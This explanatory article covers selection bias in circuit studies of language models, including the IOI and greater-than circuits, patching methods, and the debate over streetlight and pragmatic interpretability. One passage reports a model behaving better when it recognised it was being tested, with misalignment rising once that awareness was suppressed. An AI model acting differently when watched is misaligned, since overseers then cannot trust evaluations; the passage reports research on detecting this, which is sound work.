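# Selection bias toward behaviours with single-token answers in circuit studies of language models

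## What does a circuit study measure, and why does it start from one predicted token?

A circuit study tries to explain how a language model performs one particular task by finding a circuit, the subset of the model's components and connections that is responsible for that behaviour on a given set of prompts. Such studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, which Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe as the attempt to specify a neural network's computation completely, ideally in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Nobody can yet do that for a whole language model, so researchers study one behaviour at a time. In the best-known case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave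 a drink to" with "Mary", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI).

### From tokens to logits

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Many common first names are single tokens for GPT-2, while rarer names split into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for coming next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. One run from input to logits is called a forward pass. To write more than one token, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again.

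Inside a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and the attention heads and MLPs in each layer add to it. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of the sentence can copy information from the position of "Mary". MLPs are small feed-forward networks that process the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream, and much of the later work relies on their observation that it is only a sum.

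To get the logits, the model compares the final vector at the last position with a fixed direction for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of "Mary" is the dot product of the final vector with the direction for "Mary". Since the final vector is a sum, the dot product splits into a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in full; in words it comes to this:

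logit of "Mary" = contribution of the starting vector + contributions of all heads + contributions of all MLPs

A researcher can therefore measure how much any one head adds to the scores of "Mary" and "John". If it adds 3 to the score of "Mary" and 1 to the score of "John", it raises "Mary" by 2 relative to "John".

The sum is only approximate because the model rescales the whole vector just before the final comparison (layer normalisation), and the scaling factor depends on everything the components have added. Elhage and colleagues treat the factor as a variable weight on the terms of the sum. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for it, found that the corrections were complicated and changed the plots little, and left them out.

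A more serious gap is that a head's output also feeds every later component. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that a later head may amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, and an MLP may turn a vector that favours no answer into one that does. So an early head can be indispensable even if it contributes almost nothing directly. To find such heads, researchers have to intervene on the model and measure what changes.

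### The steps, on one example

A study begins with a behaviour. Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and a short rule solves it: output the name that appears only once in the sentence. They generated prompts by filling the slots in 15 sentence templates from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Each of these words is a single token, so the second "John" is at the same position in every sentence from a given template, and they could average a head's output at that position over many sentences.

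Each prompt then needs a corrupted partner, a copy without the information that determines the answer. For IOI, the partner has the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", so no name is the obvious completion.

The score is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The figure has a direct reading. Softmax divides both names' scores by the same sum, so the sum cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

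P("Mary") / P("John") = e^(logit of "Mary" − logit of "John") = e^3.56 ≈ 35

For a prompt with exactly that difference, the model gives the right name, "Mary", about 35 times the probability of the wrong one, "John". This ratio leaves out every other word the model could predict. The average probability of the right name was 49%, so on a prompt that matched both averages, "John" would get about 1.4% and other words would get the remaining half.

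Probability fits the model's arithmetic badly as a score because components add to logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Measured in logits, its effect is 2 in both cases. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's also removes the effect of anything that raises both equally, such as a component that only signals that some name comes next.

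The researcher then looks for the components that affect the score. The standard tool is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. First the model reads a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves every component's output. Next it reads a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which has the answer "Rome". Then it reads the corrupted prompt again while the researcher overwrites one component's output with the saved one. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 units that separate the first two runs, or 75%. Repeating this for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads shows which heads carry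 the difference between the two prompts.

Copying clean outputs into a corrupted run identifies components that are enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted outputs into a clean run identifies components the model needs to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that works only when it receives the right signal from both A and B. Copying A's clean output into a corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, because B's signal is still wrong, but copying A's corrupted output into a clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of the two signals, copying A's clean output restores the answer, and copying its corrupted output does no harm because B still provides the right signal.

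Ordinary patching lets a change affect everything later in the network. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the changed output along only one chosen route, such as from a head directly to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values.

The components with large effects become the candidate circuit. For indirect object identification (IOI), these were 26 attention heads that together detect the repeated name and copy the other name to the output.

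The last step is to test the circuit alone by ablating everything outside it, which means removing those components' contributions. The crudest way is to set their outputs to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They instead replaced the outputs with their averages over the three-name prompts. Averages over the IOI prompts would have leaked part of the solution, because those prompts always repeat a name and the averages would preserve that information.

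Faithfulness is the share of the full model's score that the circuit reproduces under this treatment. The usual formula, which Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, set out and criticise, is:

faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (model score − corrupted score)

Suppose the full model scores 4 on the clean prompts and 1 on the corrupted ones, and the circuit alone scores 3 on the clean ones. The circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 67%. A faithfulness of 100% means the circuit matches the model, and 0% means it does no better than the model does without the relevant information. Wang and colleagues reported a simpler figure, the circuit's score as a share of the model's, which is the same formula with the corrupted score set to zero. Their circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives 87%.

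The formula divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so that gap needs to be wide. Wu and Barez report that the result is typically between 0 and 1 on curated tasks such as IOI. They then applied the formula to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the corrupted version, and the circuit scored 0.10. The faithfulness was 2.15, which can't sensibly be read as a share. Wu and Barez propose a different formula for such cases. Researchers who keep the usual one have a reason to prefer tasks that the model does well but fails after a small change to the prompt.

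### What changes when the answer is a paragraph

IOI suits this procedure partly because the whole answer, "Mary", is a single prediction. The score can therefore be read in one place, from the logits at the last position. One forward pass produces those logits, so everything that caused the answer happened in that pass, where a patch can reach it. The sentence also contains the wrong answer, whose logit is subtracted.

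The arithmetic gets harder when answers are longer than one token. For example, the right and wrong answers might both be rarer names that take two tokens each. The probability of each name is the probability of its first token times the probability of its second token given the first. The first tokens can be compared as before. At the second token, the input differs between the two names, so the logits come from separate passes and their softmax sums don't cancel. The comparison is then no longer a plain difference of logits, so it can't be divided neatly into what each head added.

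If we instead ask the model for a paragraph explaining who got the drink and why, many different paragraphs would be right, and there is no obvious wrong one to use in the subtraction. Someone could grade the text, but the model doesn't compute that grade, and no head adds to it the way heads add to a logit.

Tracing causes is also harder over several tokens. If a patch changes the third word, the altered word becomes part of the input for predicting the fourth, and a few words later the patched and unpatched runs contain different texts whose positions no longer correspond. One way to avoid this is to feed the model a fixed paragraph, since one forward pass yields a prediction at every position. But then the score reflects how well the model predicts that exact wording, and in a paragraph of 200 tokens it averages over many commas and articles that have little to do with the behaviour being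 studied.

Studies of longer outputs often still measure one token for this reason. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), for example, decomposes the logit at the first step of the model's answer. Wu and Barez, who set out to move beyond toy tasks, score MMLU questions by comparing the probability of the correct option with the average probability of the three incorrect ones.

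### Selection bias in this setting

Selection bias arises when the rule for choosing a sample is related to what is being measured. In circuit research, the sample is the set of behaviours that researchers have explained, and a behaviour enters it largely because the field's tools can explain it. Conclusions drawn from these behaviours may therefore not apply to the rest of what a model does.

Selection bias is a separate worry from whether a given circuit is correct. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the prompts that produced them, and a circuit can be entirely right about its prompts while giving a poor idea of the model at large. For example, the IOI circuit has 26 heads and includes 1.1% of the model's pairs of a head and a token position, but that doesn't show that models generally work with small, separable sets of parts. A literature made up of successful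 studies would contain mostly small circuits whether or not they are the norm. If a model spread a behaviour thinly over most of its components, each patch would move the score only slightly, and the study would probably end without a circuit to publish.

How much this selection bias distorts our understanding of language models depends on whether behaviours that are easy to study tend to share a particular kind of mechanism. If a model uses much the same mechanisms for a one-word completion and an open-ended explanation, studying the completion introduces little bias.

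The same selection bias affects which model components get studied. Elhage and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because they "got a lot more early traction" there than with MLPs, and they call the neglect of MLPs a major weakness of their work. Wang and colleagues also intervened only on heads in their main experiments, although removing every MLP after the first left GPT-2 small unable to do the task.

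## Why did researchers pick behaviours like these?

Before the IOI paper came out, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind it, publicly asked for more behaviours to study. Redwood described what made a good candidate, so the request shows the selection criteria in the researchers' own words.

The task had to occur in GPT-2 small's training data. Ideally, a regular expression (a search pattern for text) could find every instance. Acronyms meet this criterion. After "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", the model continues with "BGA", and it is easy to search for a run of capitalised words before an opening bracket. Indirect object identification (IOI) meets it less well, because it is harder to find exactly the sentences that involve it.

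The task also had to have a simple heuristic that solved it, preferably one a researcher could write as a short Python function. For acronyms, the heuristic is to join the first letters of the capitalised words and close the bracket. It didn't need to work every time, since some real acronyms don't follow it.

Finally, GPT-2 small had to implement the heuristic. To meet this requirement, the model's output only had to correlate with the heuristic's answer, and the expected answer didn't need to rank first. Because this checks only outputs, a model can pass without using the heuristic to compute its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A person might do the sum with simple carries, but the model had learned a method based on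 Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Redwood Research didn't ask for single-token answers. It thought acronyms and induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) best met its criteria. Induction breaks naturally into single predictions, but an acronym with its closing bracket takes more than one. The list of promising examples also included email addresses and image file names, such as "dog_in_house.jpg" for a picture described as "A dog in my house".

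At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda, a co-author of both guides to patching discussed earlier, advised newcomers to pick behaviours where the model outputs one token and there are two natural answers, one right and one wrong, so that they could study the difference between the answers' logits. He also expected the most tractable problems to be roughly algorithmic and common in the training data. IOI was his model case. Researchers often call a behaviour with all these features crisp. The single token and the pair of answers make the logit difference usable as a measure, but they have no bearing on whether the behaviour matters.

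Nanda's advice also favoured some mechanisms over others. He thought it made sense that IOI relies mostly on attention heads, because the task is about moving a name from one place to another. To predict "sundae" after "ice cream", however, the model has to combine "ice" and "cream", since neither "ice rink" nor "clotted cream" should lead to "sundae". This probably needs MLPs, which researchers understood much less well, so Nanda told beginners to expect such tasks to be harder. Anyone who followed this advice would tend to choose behaviours based on copying, which adds to the field's neglect of MLPs.

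### "Streetlight interpretability"

Wang and colleagues picked a task they thought they could explain, and they recognised that this favours behaviours that are easy to interpret. In a post that accompanied their paper, they called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", which recalls the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. They thought IOI was probably unrepresentative both of how hard interpretability is in general and of the behaviours that people might want to understand.

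Researchers preferred algorithmic tasks to soft heuristics, such as predicting a word because it often follows the previous one. One reason was that algorithmic tasks have discrete steps, such as noticing the repeated name in indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues expected such tasks to be more likely to produce discrete components that a researcher can find.

Researchers also chose algorithmic behaviours because a single circuit is more likely to produce most of such a behaviour, whereas an ensemble of circuits may produce a heuristic one. An ensemble makes it much harder to choose prompts. If the model handled half of the prompts with one circuit and half with another, an average over all the prompts would mix the two, and the resulting diagram might describe neither.

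Wang and colleagues weren't sure that IOI itself met these expectations. The logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% across their prompts, which they couldn't explain. They suspected that the model used subtly different circuits for different templates and that they had found the one most active overall.

They also suspected that most language model behaviours consist of many correlations and heuristics spread across the model. They formed this view while struggling to explain one part of the IOI circuit, so it was far from an established result. But if they were right, compact circuits like the one for IOI are the exception.

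### The case for starting with easy behaviours

Nanda himself asked why anyone should care about a cherry-picked task in a model with only about 100 million parameters. He answered that researchers had learned things from IOI that apply more widely. One of these was redundancy, in which backup heads take over when researchers disable the heads that copy the right name.

Another reason was that models reuse parts, so explaining one easy behaviour can make the next one easier to explain. GPT-2 small has induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they also help detect that a name has appeared before. Nanda thought their role there would have been much harder to understand if earlier researchers hadn't already worked out how induction heads operate.

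Easy cases also help to develop and test methods. Wang and colleagues developed path patching while working on IOI. Once researchers understand a circuit well, they can try a less laborious technique on it and see what the technique misses. Nanda had in mind techniques such as probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from a model's internal activations.

In an early version of their work, Wang and colleagues ablated heads using averages over indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Those averages leaked part of the solution, so removing the heads that detect the repeated name seemed to do little harm. This kind of mistake is easier to notice when a researcher already knows what information the task requires.

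Finally, Nanda argued that the groundwork was good enough for newcomers to find circuits in real models. He counted perhaps three published examples of well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20. He conceded that research on less cherry-picked problems is "what we actually want", but advised beginners to learn on a tractable problem and move on to harder ones later.

The claim about general lessons has held up fairly well, though this wasn't certain at the time. Nanda himself asked whether backup heads were a side effect of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. He also noted that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size trained without dropout, seemed to solve IOI by combining MLPs. But in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team listed the kind of self-repair seen in IOI among the reasons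 why near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach.

Sharkey and colleagues report that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have been less successful than work on easier, hand-picked tasks.

### The critics

In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published a series of posts that judged interpretability by its usefulness to engineers. He divided circuit research into proposing a mechanism and testing whether the model uses it. He thought proposing was harder because it resembles program synthesis (automatically writing programs that fit a given behaviour), which doesn't scale well to large problems.

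Casper argued that circuit studies had avoided this difficulty by choosing processes so simple that a person could easily write the program by hand, and that such tasks don't need deep learning. His argument applies directly to Redwood Research, whose gold standard was a heuristic that a Python function could implement. He concluded that explaining toy problems by hand would do little for real ones, and that circuit research could become practically relevant only if researchers automated the work of proposing mechanisms.

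One reader replied that solving toy problems has many times in science led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper accepted this but thought that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering. He saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuit research.

Researchers have since automated parts of this work, but mostly not the step that Casper thought was the bottleneck. Sharkey and colleagues describe tools that search for the components relevant to a task. These tools don't explain what each component does, and a person still has to pick the behaviour and define the task.

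Casper also warned against reading too much into a subnetwork that performs a task in isolation. He cited an experiment in which researchers got a random, untrained network to do a task just by deleting the weights that hurt performance. The remaining weights do the task, but it would be odd to say that they explain how the original network worked. This concern applies to any circuit supported mainly by a faithfulness score. It applies less to the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues also tested what individual heads do.

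One of Redwood's own researchers raised a different criticism in a forum discussion, doubting that studying IOI in GPT-2 small was much more interesting than training a small model on IOI sentences and interpreting that. The researcher had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of text like GPT-2's training data, and the task as formulated seemed far from central to that text. The public request, however, had described IOI as abundant in the training text. Both may be true if sentences that loosely fit the pattern are common but sentences like the templates are rare. In that case, the templates are a poor sample of what the model learned to do.

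Another participant in the discussion leaned towards the toy model because language models seem to make heavy use of superposition. This means packing more features into a network than it has neurons, so that different features share the same parts. A narrow set of prompts may not reveal most of what a component does. With broader prompts, other features and circuits become active, and the original explanation may turn out to be misleading. A researcher can study a toy model on everything it was trained to do, so the explanation is more likely to be true of that model. But a toy model may not use superposition at all, and it's unclear how much it reveals about a large one.

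The Redwood researcher still saw a use for narrow sets of prompts. If a model behaves strangely on a particular kind of input, people will want an explanation that covers that input. This is a reason to study a narrow behaviour that someone is worried about, but it doesn't help justify studying IOI, which nobody was worried about.

Sharkey and 28 colleagues, including Nanda and Casper, made much of this criticism in a 2025 review of their own field, though the review doesn't necessarily reflect the views of each author. Under the heading "Streetlight Interpretability", they write that researchers deliberately chose tasks that were simple to define and study, and that this gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary task.

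Sharkey and colleagues also make a more basic objection: people define the tasks. A circuit study begins with a category such as "indirect object identification", and the model may not divide up its work that way. Their review cites evidence that a model's performance varies widely between prompts within one task, which implies that a circuit can approximate the average well and individual prompts badly. Choosing harder or more natural tasks would not solve this problem. They suggest it may be worth learning the division into tasks from the model instead.

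### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In the 2025 post, Google DeepMind announced that Nanda's team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with that awareness and subtracted it, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

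Redwood Research chose behaviours that GPT-2 small could perform. Google DeepMind later recommended against using toy models and tiny language models, such as GPT-2 small, for open-ended exploration, because they are so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. The team thinks projects on such models can still be worthwhile, but holds them to a higher standard. It instead recommends studying behaviours such as deception in deployed models and long chains of reasoning, where the answer depends on thousands of sampled tokens and many standard techniques fail.

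In a footnote, the team said what it thought the earlier successes had in common. Networks seem to have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure and have made little progress on the heuristics. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar in 2022, and this view comes from people who had spent years on the ambitious version of the project. It is still an impression, and the team said its change of direction didn't depend on it.

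Outside critics Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had already made a harsher criticism in May, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. Nanda's team disagreed and listed several partial successes, including the discovery that models sometimes plan ahead.

Proxy tasks also introduce a selection bias, because a behaviour now has to come with something measurable. Google DeepMind warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy. Its example is a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which would do well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later forum post, makes a stronger complaint. It argues that interpretability methods require extra resources and are now compared with methods that never look inside the model, so the work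 that survives may not be the work that produced the most understanding.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team a few days after the DeepMind post, is the most direct defence of the original ambition. It argues that full understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems that look very different from current ones, and that circuits have improved. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity to IOI with about half a dozen channels and neurons, whereas every head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels. They also pass a stricter test, in which researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training distribution rather than over the task's own prompts.

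The author acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the newer circuits come from models that OpenAI trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. The author guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models. Even if it can, the model and the test have improved, but the behaviours are still about as simple as IOI. A commenter questioned the goal itself, arguing that no one could hold all the detail of a large model in mind and that a researcher who settles for less is already close to the pragmatic position.

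*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends research without an immediate use. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, compared the present moment to 1609, when Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky without a practical reason. One reader objected that Galileo was wrestling with the great scientific questions of his time, not idly curious. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and edited the essay to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. His own examples of important questions are what thinking, belief and meaning are. The essay supports studying models without a practical goal, but it gives little support to choosing a behaviour because its answer fits in one token.

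## How were the indirect object and greater-than circuits found?

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with path patching. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, then used the same method to explain how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number greater than 32. Variengien worked on both studies. Both teams started at the model's output and worked back through the network, and both circuits depend on the teams' decisions about the prompts.

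### The choices behind the IOI prompts

The published circuit rests on several choices that Wang and colleagues made:

- Every prompt comes from one of 15 templates, with the two names in either order. An opening clause mentions two people, and the next clause repeats one of them as its subject. In 13 templates that person then gives the other something. In the remaining two, the person "said to" the other.
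- Every name, place and object that fills a slot is one token long.
- The answer is the last word of the sentence, and the score compares it with only one alternative, the repeated name.
- The corrupted prompts keep the template but contain three unrelated names. An early version of the study took its averages for ablation from the IOI prompts instead.
- Only attention heads can belong to the circuit. MLPs, layer normalisation and the embeddings (the starting vectors for the tokens) run as usual in every experiment.

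These rules leave out sentences with surnames, a third person, or "she" in place of a name. They also leave out sentences that mention the recipient twice, which turned out to matter.

GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of the prompts that remain, but it does worse with some names than others. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on all of the roughly nine million prompts that the templates allow with the names in one order, and found that it fails for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa.

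### How "Mary" reaches the output

At each position, an attention head computes a vector called the query and compares it with another vector, the key, from every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to that key's position. The head then copies in a third vector, the value, from each position in proportion to the attention.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) read this signal from the second "John" and pass it to the name-mover heads, which attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy them to the output. The signal steers the name-mover heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

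The whole circuit has seven classes of heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, and both numbers start from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", and so also detect the repetition |
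| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the names they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads in the opposite order. They began by patching each head's direct path to the logits with its output on a three-name prompt. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, which suggested that these heads write the answer.

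Several checks supported the idea that the three heads copy names. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues also passed the vector at a name's position through a head as if the head attended only there, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

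Wang and colleagues then used path patching to find which heads influence the queries of the name movers, since the query determines where a head attends. They found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched the paths from all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals. One says which name is the repeated one, and the other says where it first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. With random names in the same arrangement, only the position signal survives, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the name kept but the positions of the two people swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried:

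logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position term is 1 if that signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other person. The name term is 1 if the name is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the other person's. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

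This experiment relies on the templates because swapping a position signal between two prompts is only meaningful if the names are in matching positions in both. That's easy to arrange when the template's wording is fixed and every filler is one token long.

Wang and colleagues traced the position signal back to the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads there attend to the first "John", while two induction heads attend to "went". The induction heads attend to "went" because previous-token heads have copied information about "John" to that position. Giving the duplicate-token and induction heads a wrong position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the reduction from doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect.

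Wang and colleagues didn't work out how induction heads, which usually help to continue a repeated sequence, come to provide a position signal. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

Later work supports the main connections. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced credit for the answer backwards through a single run of the model, without patching. Across 100 IOI prompts, they checked three connections that Wang and colleagues had named: S-inhibition heads feeding the queries of name movers, duplicate-token and induction heads feeding the values of S-inhibition heads, and previous-token heads feeding the keys of induction heads. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces and ranked near the top. Because two very different methods agree, these connections are unlikely to be artefacts of patching, at least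 for prompts of this kind.

### Heads that lower the right answer, and heads in reserve

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so they normally work against the right answer. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logits of the names they attend to. When Wang and colleagues removed both heads from the circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above that of the full model. They guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which may reduce its average loss because confident wrong predictions incur a very high loss.

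*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied the larger GPT-2 medium and found a negative head that acts more selectively. The paper describes this head as directly lowering the score of the repeated name without interfering with the heads that copy the right one. In GPT-2 small, researchers later identified 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits this finding to McDougall and colleagues and lists the head under that name among its IOI components. The effect of 10.7 on names in the IOI prompts is probably one case of this more general behaviour.

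Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking that they had identified every name mover. They removed all three at once and expected the circuit to break, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the right name instead, and head 10.7 had switched from lowering the score to raising it.

Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads as backups. They chose the heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two attend to both names equally, one prefers "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers the score for "John". The circuit's boundary is therefore partly a matter of judgement. Their abstract on the conference website counts 28 heads in seven classes, while the paper's later version counts 26 heads.

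### The tests the IOI circuit passed and failed

The full circuit scored 87% on faithfulness, with a logit difference 0.46 away from the model's. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit with 13 heads, half as many, and no negative or backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. By faithfulness alone, the naive circuit would therefore be the better explanation, even though it leaves out heads that demonstrably affect the answer.

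Wang and colleagues added a completeness test for this reason. Suppose a model has two separate routes to an answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, yet it misses half of the mechanism. Removing that route from both the circuit and the full model exposes the gap, because the circuit then fails while the model carries on. For a set of heads K inside the circuit, the incompleteness score is:

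incompleteness = |score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every subset K of its heads. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. They tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and the full circuit's scores were small. The naive circuit did clearly worse on these tests because the model kept working without its name movers, while the naive circuit had no other heads to replace them.

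Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads that gave bad scores, adding whichever head changed the score most at each step. The incompleteness scores reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference, and the full circuit failed about as badly as the naive one. One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and they couldn't say how to interpret it. The failure shows that the model has some way of doing the task, or of failing at it, that the circuit lacks.

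The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. Once they had removed that set, removing the head itself changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference in every case. This threshold is low, but it rules out heads that do nothing. Removing the S-inhibition head 8.10 cut the score from 1.01 to 0.24, while for the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 it moved only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test counts a change in either direction, so head 9.6 passed even though the score rose from 1.91 to 2.11 when Wang and colleagues removed it after the other two name movers.

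All of these tests left the MLPs running, so the circuit they tested was 26 heads plus every MLP. Removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, while removing any later one alone had little effect. Removing all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. We still don't know what the MLPs contribute, and any explanation in terms of heads alone leaves their contribution out.

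Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. They generated new prompts from the same 15 template families and replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. The circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. The model gets so few prompts wrong that this disagreement barely affects an average score.

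Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 head-position pairs to the circuit raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Some of the missing heads change what the S-inhibition and name-mover heads attend to, so the errors come partly from the known mechanism receiving different inputs. The published circuit therefore explains GPT-2 small's correct answers on IOI well but its errors poorly.

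Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. The model relies on finding the repeated name, so they repeated both names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the drink. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. Adding a mention of "John" instead didn't cause more errors, so the extra sentence can't by itself explain the increase. They acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. The circuit also doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, because no template repeats that name.

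### Why the greater-than prompts leave out 1700

Hanna and colleagues wanted to study a simple mathematical ability in ordinary-looking text. They used the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the first two digits of a year and YY is the last two. They took 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "voyage", "marriage" and "plague", from FrameNet, a database of word meanings.

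GPT-2 splits "1732" into two tokens, "17" and "32", so a complete end year would take two predictions. Hanna and colleagues therefore ended the prompt with the first half of the end year, leaving the model only one token to predict.

This creates a problem with some years. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, merges strings that occur often, so common years are single tokens, including multiples of 100 and years in the 1900s. In ordinary text, "1700" is always one token, never "17" followed by "00". The probability of "00" after "17" might be low only because this pair of tokens doesn't occur, so a low value wouldn't show that the model treats 1700 as too early.

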